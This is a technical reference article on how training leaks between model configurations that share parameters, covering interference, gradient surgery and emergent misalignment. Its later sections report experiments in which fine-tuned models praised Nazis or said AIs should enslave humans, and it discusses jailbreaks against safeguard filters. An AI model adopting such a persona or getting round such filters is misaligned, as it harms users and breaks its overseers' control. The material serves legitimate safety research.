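# Leakage between capability configurations that share parameters

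## Configurations that share parameters, and what counts as leakage

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and the same network can run in many ways. A company may give it one set of instructions for a tutoring service and another for a coding tool, or attach a small add-on for hospital customers and leave it off for everyone else. Each way of running the network is a configuration, which shares some or all of its parameters with the others. Leakage is the effect that training meant for one configuration has on another.

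Some leakage is welcome, as when training on one programming language improves performance in another. Leakage that improves the other configuration's performance is called transfer, and leakage that worsens it is called interference. Leakage causes problems when a developer wants the configurations to differ. For example, a developer may want the public version of a model to lack a skill that the hospital version has, or may want an abusive character written for a game to appear only in that game.

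### How training changes a network

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network is in use. Large models have billions of them. Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, from a particular input. During training, a loss function measures how badly the network predicted the text that came next. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, whether the loss would rise or fall, and how fast, if that parameter increased slightly. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a broad range of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that starts from the pretrained parameters and uses selected examples.

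In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter, and nothing in a gradient marks which configuration the example was for. Some leakage is therefore normal, and keeping the configurations separate takes extra work.

### Selecting a configuration

The simplest way to select a configuration is through the prompt. A system prompt contains instructions that the developer places before the user's message. It may set out a task or a persona, which is a consistent pattern of behaviour that the model can take on. Researchers have also built password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a certain string. All these configurations use the same parameters and differ only in their activations, so the network has to learn both behaviours and the cue that separates them.

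Other configurations depend on switching parts of the network on or off. The common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a matrix of weights W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then uses W + BA with the adapter on and W alone with it off. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds about 65,000. Modules are extra blocks of neurons whose output is added to that of a layer's shared part. Ablating a module sets it to zero, which removes its contribution. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained networks with one such module for each of several subjects, using gradient routing to steer each subject's updates towards its own module. Mixture-of-experts networks also contain separate blocks, but a trained router usually picks the blocks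 for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the specialisms that the blocks develop do not reliably match subjects.

A filter controls what enters or leaves the network without changing its computation. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are a current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

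The safeguards rely on classifiers. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, it described these as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, a less capable model answers many of the flagged requests. On other requests, Fable and Mythos perform almost alike. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

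Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding 5.1 versions calls this arrangement "two configurations". It is a limiting case for the study of leakage because Fable and Mythos share every parameter. Training one also trains the other, and the capability that Fable's users are not supposed to reach is fully present behind the filter. Protection therefore depends entirely on the filter, and a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past the safeguards, could expose the capability. The filter may still be strong in practice. An external bug bounty on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

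Refusal training is harder to classify because fine-tuning the model to decline certain requests alters its parameters. Roland and colleagues nonetheless group it with classifiers, as "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has", which seems right as far as the capability is concerned.

### Why developers share parameters at all

The surest way to keep configurations separate is for them to share no parameters. In data filtering, a developer chooses a capability profile (the set of capabilities a configuration is meant to have), removes the training data for everything else, and trains a model from scratch on what remains. Serving N profiles this way takes N training runs, and even one run is very expensive for the largest models.

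Roland and colleagues compared five profiles: general abilities alone, and general abilities plus one of four specialist subjects. Filtering needed five training runs, while their modular network needed one. The gap grows quickly if customers want combinations of subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that four independent switches give 2⁴ = 16 profiles. Filtering would need a separate run for each. A developer can spend less on training by fine-tuning a full copy of one general model for each subject, but must then pay to keep every copy available, including those that few customers use. Adapters and modules avoid most of that expense, and prompts avoid nearly all of it.

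Besides saving money, sharing parameters can help when specialist data is scarce. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues had 16 billion tokens of general text and only about 40 million for each specialist subject. A network trained on the specialist text alone would have to learn ordinary English from that very small sample. They found that DEMix, an earlier design that gives each domain its own module but has no shared core, performs poorly for much the same reason when the amounts of data are this uneven. They also suspect that their own network did better on the subjects it kept because it had trained on the others. On this evidence, the shared parameters that let an unwanted capability spread also make the specialist configurations perform well.

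### What can go wrong

Unwanted leakage has three outcomes, which call for different tests. First, a capability or trait may appear where the developer did not want it. For example, the public version might answer laboratory questions meant for the hospital version. Second, training may damage another capability, as when fine-tuning for legal work makes the network worse at arithmetic. Third, a capability may remain hidden in a configuration that should lack it. This is easy to miss because the configuration fails every question about the capability and looks safe, but a little fine-tuning brings the capability back.

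It also matters whether a capability or a trait leaks. Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A trait is a tendency in behaviour, such as flattering the user or giving unsafe advice. A network needs a lot of specific information to answer virology questions, and training on contract law will not supply it. When Roland and colleagues switched off the module for a subject, loss rose mainly on a sparse set of tokens particular to that subject.

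A trait probably requires much less new learning than a capability. A pretrained network can already produce both careful and reckless advice, because its training text contained both, so fine-tuning only has to shift the balance. That shift is not obviously limited to one subject, which is one way to understand emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. The contrast between traits and capabilities is rough, because capabilities also draw on general skills that spread easily, but it affects what an experimenter can measure. A developer can leave most virology out of a training set, but would struggle to assemble a large body of human writing with no bad advice in it.

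### A working measure

The following ratio measures the first outcome, in which a capability appears where it should be absent. It is a working measure devised for this reference, not an established metric.

leakage = (score with the capability switched off − never-trained score) / (score with it switched on − never-trained score)

The never-trained score comes from a comparable model that was never trained on the data for the capability. A leakage of 0 means the switched-off configuration does no better than that model, and a leakage of 1 means switching the capability off does not change the score. Suppose a network scores 80% on a virology test with the capability switched on and 35% with it switched off, while the never-trained model scores 30%. Leakage is then (35 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 5/50 = 0.1.

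Without the never-trained baseline, the switched-off configuration appears to keep 35/80 of the capability, or about 0.44, if the experimenter measures from zero. If the test has four options per question and the experimenter measures from the 25% that guessing would earn, the figure is 10/55, or about 0.18. Both figures overstate the leakage, because a model with no virology training can still rule out silly answers and apply general biology.

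The effect can be large in real experiments. Roland and colleagues trained small networks on two million synthetic children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. They scored each network by its compute ratio, the fraction of a full-data model's training needed to reach the same loss. A filtered model that had never trained on stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still scored 0.65 on them, presumably because they share most of their language with other stories. The modular network scored 0.61 with its module for that topic off. Retained topics averaged 0.95, so a naive comparison would put leakage at almost two-thirds of the capability (0.61/0.95). With 0.95 as the switched-on score, the working measure gives (0.61 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65), or about −0.13, which means no leakage.

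A baseline has to be comparable in size. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues found that filtered models fell further behind full-data models on the missing subject as both grew, although larger filtered models still predicted it better than smaller ones. The baseline also has to be trained without data on that subject, which depends on good labels. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data and treated that half as general text, the supposedly filtered models reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they should have lacked. A proper baseline also requires its own training run, which is a serious obstacle for anyone studying the largest models.

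The ratio becomes unstable when the switched-on score is barely above the baseline. It also depends on the scale of the score, so a leakage of 0.1 measured in test accuracy may not be 0.1 when measured in compute ratio. It does not measure damage to other capabilities.

A low value also doesn't show that the capability is gone. Suppression stops a capability from showing in outputs, whether or not the network still stores it. Removal is a stronger condition, which requires the model to be no better able to use or relearn the capability than the never-trained baseline. Experimenters tell the two apart by elicitation, usually a brief round of fine-tuning on the missing subject. Roland and colleagues did this with 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens. They tested several methods, including MaxEnt, a form of unlearning (further training meant to remove a capability from a finished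 model) that pushes the model towards maximum uncertainty on the unwanted subject. MaxEnt produced low scores, but the fine-tuning mostly reversed them.

The baseline needs the same fine-tuning, since any model will learn something from half a million tokens. With much more data, even a filtered model should partly recover the capability. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the switched-off configuration in the virology example from 35% to 75%, and the never-trained model from 30% to 40%. If the switched-on score stays at 80%, leakage after elicitation is 35/40, or about 0.9, compared with 0.1 in the first test.

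### Four accounts of leakage

In the interference account, tasks compete for the same parameters, so an update that lowers the loss on one task may raise it on another. In the persona account, fine-tuning shifts a character that the model takes on in many contexts, so a narrow lesson spreads to those contexts. In the cue account, the network ties a behaviour to a looser signal than the developer intended, so prompts that merely resemble the training context trigger it. The account based on separation in the weights attributes leakage to updates to shared parameters, and the corresponding remedy is to decide during training which parameters each kind of data may change.

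## Leakage as interference between tasks

The interference account applies most directly when two configurations, such as a coding assistant and a maths tutor, differ only in their prompts. Training one updates parameters the other also uses, which may make the other worse (interference) or, if both benefit from the same adjustment, improve it (transfer).

### Catastrophic interference

The problem is older than language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network and simple addition. They trained the network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit until it answered all of them correctly, then on the 17 that add two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People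 who learn one list of word pairs and then another also forget the first, but gradually. Researchers call the abrupt loss in networks catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen. Many early remedies made the network's representations of different items overlap less, for example by boosting the few most active neurons for each input and damping the rest. These sparser networks forgot less, but they generalised less well to new examples.

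Some findings from that period are relevant to current models. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks often relearned material very quickly after seeming to forget it, although later work found cases of deeper forgetting. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared if they first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. Large language models get a great deal of such pretraining, which may be why they tend to lose only part of an old skill during later training.

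### Gradients that agree or conflict

Suppose a network with parameters θ has two tasks, A and B, with losses L_A and L_B and gradients g_A and g_B. One training step on B, with step size η, moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_B. For a small step, the change in A's loss is roughly A's gradient times the movement:

L_A(θ − ηg_B) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The inner product g_A · g_B is found by multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. If it is positive, a small step on B also lowers A's loss (transfer). If it is negative, the step raises A's loss (interference). If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and the step leaves A's loss almost unchanged. For example, if a model has two parameters, with g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (−1, 1), the inner product is −2 + 1 = −1, so a step of size 0.1 on B raises A's loss by about 0.1. Researchers usually report the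 cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is the inner product divided by the product of their lengths and ranges from −1 to 1.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, built a training method on this idea, called PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients). When two tasks' gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

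g_B′ = g_B − [(g_A · g_B) / ‖g_A‖²] g_A

In the example, ‖g_A‖² is 5, so g_B′ = (−1, 1) + 0.2 × (2, 1) = (−0.6, 1.2). The inner product of g_B′ with g_A is zero, so this step no longer raises task A's loss to first order. Progress on task B falls by a tenth, from g_B · g_B = 2 to g_B · g_B′ = 1.8. PCGrad adjusts g_A in the same way, using the original g_B, and adds the two adjusted gradients. It leaves gradients unchanged if they do not conflict.

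Yu and colleagues argued that conflict between gradients does damage when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss also curves sharply. Conflict alone, they thought, is not harmful, because a step along the average gradient should still lower the average loss. But when one gradient is much larger, it dominates the step, and sharp curvature means the step helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than expected from the gradients. PCGrad improved performance by more than 30 percentage points in their tests on reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's own attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

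The inner product of two tasks' gradients is a sum over the model's parts, so conflict in one part can cancel agreement in another. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore applied the projection separately to each module, such as an attention block, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP block, which processes each token on its own. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on a mixture of maths and chat. Compared with plain mixing, modular surgery raised the average score by 4.5 points for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama, only slightly more than the 3.8 and 4.2 points gained by surgery on the whole-model gradient. The difference was larger when they added instruction following as a third domain. Llama then averaged 27.3 with plain mixing, 30.3 with whole-model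 surgery and 32.6 with modular surgery.

### Curvature

The first-order formula predicts that equal steps from the same point will affect both tasks equally, because g_A · g_B equals g_B · g_A, yet measured effects are often lopsided. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on one domain and then on another. Training on maths after science cut the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, while training on science after maths raised the maths score slightly, from 82.8% to 83.3%. These were long runs from different starting points, so they do not contradict a formula for single small steps, but the formula clearly omits much of what affects interference. It is especially uninformative about a task that the network has just finished learning, because g_A is then close to zero, and so is g_A · g_B.

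Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, define interference over a whole stage of training. Let θ_A* be the parameters after training on A, and δ_B the total displacement that later training on B causes. Interference is A's loss after that displacement minus its loss before:

Δ(A←B) = L_A(θ_A* + δ_B) − L_A(θ_A*)

A positive value means damage and a negative value means transfer. The change splits into two terms:

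Δ(A←B) = g_A · δ_B + ½ δ_Bᵀ H̄_A δ_B

The Hessian of A's loss is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how fast the gradient changes in each direction. H̄_A is a weighted average of the Hessian along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones, which makes the equation exact for any smooth loss. If training on A has nearly converged, the first term is usually small and the second can dominate. The damage then depends on how far B's training moves the parameters in directions that A is sensitive to.

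Suppose the first term is zero, A's loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and training on B moves the parameters by 0.2 in each. The first movement raises A's loss by ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2 and the second by ½ × 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.002. Undoing only the first movement would remove 99% of the increase, even though the two movements are the same size.

A little more training on A would work nearly as well. With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient descent halves the error in the steep direction, since 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and barely changes the error in the flat one. Five steps reduce A's excess loss from 0.202 to about 0.002. A small change in a sensitive direction can therefore raise the loss substantially and still be quick to repair. The curvature term can also make the effects lopsided, because B's loss has its own Hessian.

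### How question answering damaged maths

Ding and colleagues tested this account on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order, with 5,120 examples for each. They then briefly trained it on maths again.

| Test | Original model | After code | After maths | After question answering | After writing | After maths refresh |
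|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 | 66.04 |
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 | 51.05 |
| Question answering | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 | 62.49 |
| Writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 | 85.96 |

Code training alone raised the maths score by 16 points. The maths score peaked after the maths stage, then fell by almost nine points over the next two stages, mostly during question-answering training. The code score fell by about two points after the code stage, and the question-answering score did not fall.

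Conflict between whole-model gradients does not explain the drop. In a separate run that mixed all four domains, the cosine similarity between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout. The two gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and agreed in others, but only weakly.

Ding and colleagues trained four specialists from the original model, one per domain, to see what each kind of training changed. Between 77% and 89% of the parameters hardly changed. In each layer, they then took the 10% of MLP neurons that had changed most in each specialist, and measured the overlap between domains as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains. When they instead took the 10% of neurons most active during each kind of task, maths and question answering overlapped most, at 0.515,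 while writing overlapped with the other domains by less than 0.3.

For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.515 means that the two domains share about 68% of their most active neurons. An overlap of 0.19 between the changed neurons means that about 32% are shared. Two random selections would overlap by only about 0.05, so the changed neurons are not really separate. Even so, the gap between 0.515 and 0.19 supports Ding and colleagues' explanation that question-answering training altered neurons that maths relies on, including many that maths training had changed little.

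When code and maths training both changed a neuron heavily, they mostly pushed it in the same direction, which fits the large gain in maths from training on code. Maths and question-answering training pushed the neurons they had both changed heavily in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21.

The refresh restored nearly all of the lost maths score with little loss in the other domains. A comparable refresh on all four domains raised the maths score only to 63.54. The first refresh took 135 steps, while the original maths stage had taken only 180 from a similar score, so the speed of the recovery is weak evidence on its own that the network still stored the lost skill.

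The rollback experiment is better evidence because it involves no further training. Ding and colleagues took the model after question-answering training and reset selected neurons to their values from before that stage. They chose neurons that were active in both domains, that question-answering training had changed a lot, and that the two kinds of training had pushed in opposite directions. Resetting 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the lost maths accuracy, while resetting a random 1.3% made maths slightly worse. Resetting 9.8% of a larger pool that included parts of the attention blocks recovered 57.4% and lowered question-answering performance by only 0.13 points. Choosing neurons by shared activity alone worked just as well if each layer kept the same quota, so the exact neurons may matter less than the layers they are in.

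Ding and colleagues also measured curvature directly. At the end of the maths stage, the maths loss curved 4.5 and 7.4 times as sharply along the rollback direction as along two matched random directions. By the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature in that direction had turned negative. The equation uses the average curvature over the whole path, which they did not measure, so this is only partial support. Each result also comes from a single training run. They found the same pattern in another model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, but its maths score fell only from 48.14 to 47.56, so this result adds little evidence.

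Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, also found that whole-model gradients predicted damage poorly. The two domains' gradients agreed in nine of their 16 repeated runs, yet some of those runs still showed substantial damage after the next update. Measures of gradient agreement at a single point correlated only weakly with later damage (−0.19 and −0.22). They found a stronger correlation, 0.40, when they measured how far each update reversed the previous update's effect on the probabilities of particular tokens, though the 95% interval was wide (0.05 to 0.69).

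A curvature estimate based on the Hessian did no better than chance at identifying which tokens would rebound (0.498, where 0.5 is guessing), and the paper's own method reached only 0.567. Curvature may well determine the damage but still be too hard to estimate for useful predictions.

### Studies that find mutual benefit

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports much less interference. The researchers started with a version of Qwen3-4B-Base fine-tuned on 14 million examples, then applied reinforcement learning to maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, either separately or in one mixture. All five specialists became better at maths than the starting model. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, the starting model scored 56.0, the coding specialist 61.6, the instruction-following specialist 67.8, the maths specialist 77.7 and the mixed model 81.2. The coding specialist still beat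 the mixed model by about two points on both coding tests. But the mixed run needed 58.3% of the computing time required to train five specialists and distil them into one model.

These results conflict less with those of Ding and colleagues than they seem to, because the effect of a second task depends on how well the network has already learned the first. In Ding and colleagues' specialists, question-answering training raised the maths score from 43.19 to 55.31 when it started from the original model, but lowered it from 66.49 to 59.90 when it came after the maths stage. The original model had a lot left to learn in maths, so the maths gradient was probably large, and any general improvement in reasoning could reduce the maths loss. After the maths stage, the model was near its peak in maths, where the first-order term is small and movement in a sensitive direction mostly does harm.

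Neither study tested this explanation, but the experiments of Yang and colleagues fit it. Training the base model on science, logic or puzzles raised its score on a maths test by 18 to 24 points, almost as much as training on maths did. Once the model had been trained on a domain, further training on another domain lowered its score in the earlier one in nine of twelve cases, by as much as 12.9 points, and never raised it by more than 0.5.

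Interference also depends on whether domains are mixed or trained in sequence. In a mixed run, an update that harms one domain is soon corrected by that domain's own examples, whereas in sequential training the harm remains until someone adds more examples from that domain. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science, then maths, then logic, it finished at 27.0% on science and 63.8% on logic. Mixing the same three domains gave 40.0% and 95.4%. Training in the opposite order, from logic to maths to science, did far better than the first sequence and gave the best maths score of all, at 84.0%.

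Mixing does not always remove interference, and the choice of domains probably explains part of the difference between studies. The domains in *To Mix or To Merge* mostly reward answers that a program can check. Cai and colleagues combined maths with open-ended chat scored by another model, and their mixed models did worse than the specialists. Even a mixture with 90% maths did worse at maths than maths alone. Earlier training could also limit what a model learned later. A model trained on chat after maths finished 9.6 points below one trained only on chat. They link this to the model's outputs becoming less varied during maths training, which left it less able to explore afterwards.

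Developers already order training stages to keep interference between tasks low. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a sequence that runs from general preferences and instruction following to maths, code and software engineering. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), treats the best order as specific to each model and its data, and domains that do not conflict can share a stage.

A shortage of capacity could also cause interference. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, trained very small networks on pairs of simple tasks. They used a statistic from quantum physics that cannot exceed 2 if one shared representation explains each task's results regardless of which task it was paired with. With three hidden neurons, the statistic averaged 2.31 and accuracy on the hardest pair was about 87%. With seven or more, the statistic was 2.00 and the networks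 performed every task perfectly.

Capacity probably doesn't fully explain the interference in larger models, where maths suffered even though most parameters hardly changed. Training does not automatically place new tasks in unused parts of a network. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 language tasks in two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and found that most neurons active in one task were also active in others. Adding separate modules does not ensure that tasks use different ones. When the researchers added eight small expert modules to each model, different tasks often selected the same ones. Some overlap is expected by chance, because each task used four of the eight modules, and two random selections would share two on average.

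### Behaviours that nobody measured

A model can score well on benchmarks and still suffer interference elsewhere. *To Mix or To Merge* tests whether each model can judge its own answers after reading the full reasoning behind them. The starting model scored 83.3 on average and the mixed model 58.1, although the mixed model was much better at the tasks. For instruction following, the judging score fell from 72.3 to 27.5. A developer who tracked only the five training domains would have missed the decline in judging.

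The equation for Δ(A←B) applies equally to judging and maths, but only after someone has chosen judging as task A, collected examples of it, and measured its gradient and curvature. It does not identify which of a model's behaviours a given update will change. A change in loss also does not translate directly into a change in behaviour. Ding and colleagues caution that their bounds on loss are not quantitative predictions of benchmark accuracy.

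The curvature term also does not account for coherent new behaviour such as emergent misalignment. It describes an old skill getting worse, because close to a minimum of A's loss the curvature is positive and any displacement raises that loss. For training on reckless medical advice to produce reckless financial advice, the update must make the financial advice more likely. To first order, this requires the gradients for the two kinds of text to point in similar directions. The interference account allows this but does not explain it. The persona account offers an explanation, since both kinds of advice could come from the same sort of character.

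## Leakage through a shared persona

If the persona account is right, two configurations can affect each other even if they share no tasks. For example, a coding tool and a companion chatbot may have different prompts but both rely on the model's default assistant character, so a bad habit trained into one could appear in the other.

### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the support for this account comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans describes the user in these examples as a novice who asks for something simple and gets flawed code with no warning.

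The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it thought about humans and AI. In some answers the model said that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it expressed admiration for the Nazis or gave dangerous advice without a warning. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the original rates of misaligned answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The rate for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, was only 4.7%.

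The researchers also trained three comparison models. The first learned from secure code and showed no misalignment. The second learned from insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason, and showed almost none. The third learned to comply with harmful requests, as a jailbroken model would. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions, whereas the original insecure-code model gave many but still refused most harmful requests. The second comparison is the most informative because both models learned to write insecure code, but only the one that hid the flaws became broadly misaligned.

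Evans explains the effect in terms of the training loss. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-behaved one to hide a flaw in a novice's code, so each training step can lower the loss by making the assistant slightly more malicious. Malice confined to coding would lower the loss just as well, but the training data contains no examples of good behaviour outside coding to preserve the rest of the assistant's character. Evans compares this to catastrophic forgetting. The effect was stronger when the researchers formatted their questions like the coding prompts, an early sign of conditional misalignment.

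Emergent misalignment does not depend on training with code. Nor does it depend on the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, since Evans reports that base models, which lack that training, show it too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4o by training on bad advice in eight subjects, including car maintenance and maths. They also produced it in a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they took this result as a hint that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has some representation of it. Some of the models trained this way described themselves, in their reasoning before an answer, as playing another character, such as a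 "bad boy persona".

### Finding a persona inside the network

These results only describe behaviour, which several different internal changes could produce. The persona account is correct only if the network contains something that is active across many contexts and that changes the model's answers when an experimenter alters it.

Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder. The activations at one layer form a vector, or long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in this case one of 2.1 million. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

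They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They then tested each one by steering, which changes the activations h while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the feature's direction and α sets the steering strength. A positive α adds the feature to the original model, and a negative α subtracts it from a misaligned one. Strong steering can turn any model's output into nonsense, so α was kept low enough that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten features had the largest effects.

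The strongest direction, named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role in chats. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The autoencoder learned its directions from pretraining text, so fine-tuning probably strengthened a direction that already existed.

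Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and the features affect different behaviours. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Different training sets also raised different mixtures of features, so "persona" is shorthand for a loose group of directions rather than a single malicious character.

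Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect quickly. About 120 examples of secure code cut the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice cut it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, even though its broad misalignment had mostly gone.

A large steering push in any direction might produce strange answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in three open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They took the features that fine-tuning had raised most in each model, then chose some by meaning and 50 at random. At their best settings, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by meaning. One feature in a fourth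 model, Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning itself.

However, only 20% of the candidate features caused misalignment, and how much a feature had risen during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it affected misalignment. A list of what changed inside a model is therefore a poor guide to what caused its behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same material did. Exposure to text about villains does not seem to be enough. Either the assistant's own replies have to show the trait, or something about model-written text makes the trait easier to learn.

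### Moving a persona from one model to another

Drake and Eberstadt used a simpler way to find a direction. They averaged a model's activations over its misaligned answers, did the same for its aligned answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction P̂. Steering adds a multiple of P̂. Ablating the direction instead removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

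h′ = h − (h · P̂) P̂

If h = (3, 4) and P̂ = (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4), while adding 2P̂ gives (5, 4).

If the direction comes from pretraining, it should also work in a model that never had the harmful fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt took P̂ from versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code and added it to other versions that shared only their pretraining with the source. This had a small but real effect. The recipients gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% with a random direction of the same length. On 20 questions not used to compute P̂, the rate in one recipient was 6.3%, against 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with no steering.

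Ablation had a larger effect. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut the misalignment rate from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. About half of the misalignment remained, so the direction is an important cause but not the only one.

Other results from the same study are evidence against a single, universal persona. P̂ had no effect in the ordinary instruction-tuned model (0 misaligned answers out of 800), although a persona vector that the researchers built by another method, without any misaligned fine-tuning, raised the rate to 11.5%. The researchers also computed a direction for each of four kinds of harmful training data. After correction for correlations common to all activations, the cosine between the code and medical directions was 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. The four directions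 seem to be largely different, with a small shared part.

The training method also mattered. Training the instruction-tuned model on insecure code with a LoRA adapter produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3%. Training on bad medical advice produced over 20% with either method. In one series of adapters, raising the rank from 1 to 64 cut broad misalignment from 10.4% to 1.3%, even though the highest-rank adapter wrote the most insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow habit separately and uses the existing persona instead.

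If that is right, the lowest-rank adapters could spread a trait most. The evidence is thin, since smaller Qwen models showed no such pattern. Steering away from P̂ during full fine-tuning on medical advice raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%. When training can lower the loss in several ways, blocking one persona direction may push it towards another solution.

### The Persona Selection Model

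Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, generalize such findings into a view of AI assistants. During pretraining, a network learns to imitate many characters because it has to predict what people, fictional figures and fictional AIs will write. Post-training, which makes the model an assistant, then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They predict that training on a reply to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt.

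Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a weight of 1% to a malicious assistant and 99% to a careful one. The malicious one hides a flaw in half of its replies, and the careful one leaves one by accident in 5%. By Bayes' rule, each flawed reply multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.05 = 10. The odds go from 1:99 to 10:99 after one example (about 9%) and to 100:99 after two (just over 50%). If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would supply it equally often, so the ratio would be 1 and the weight on malice would stay at 1%. This is how Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting, in which asking for an unwanted trait during training makes the trait less likely to appear when the instruction is absent.

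Taken literally, the calculation predicts too much misalignment. After 6,000 examples the malicious character would be almost certain, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about a fifth of the time. Other characters may fit the data equally well, such as an assistant that is hostile only when writing code. Gradient descent also adjusts parameters in small steps and need not follow Bayes' rule.

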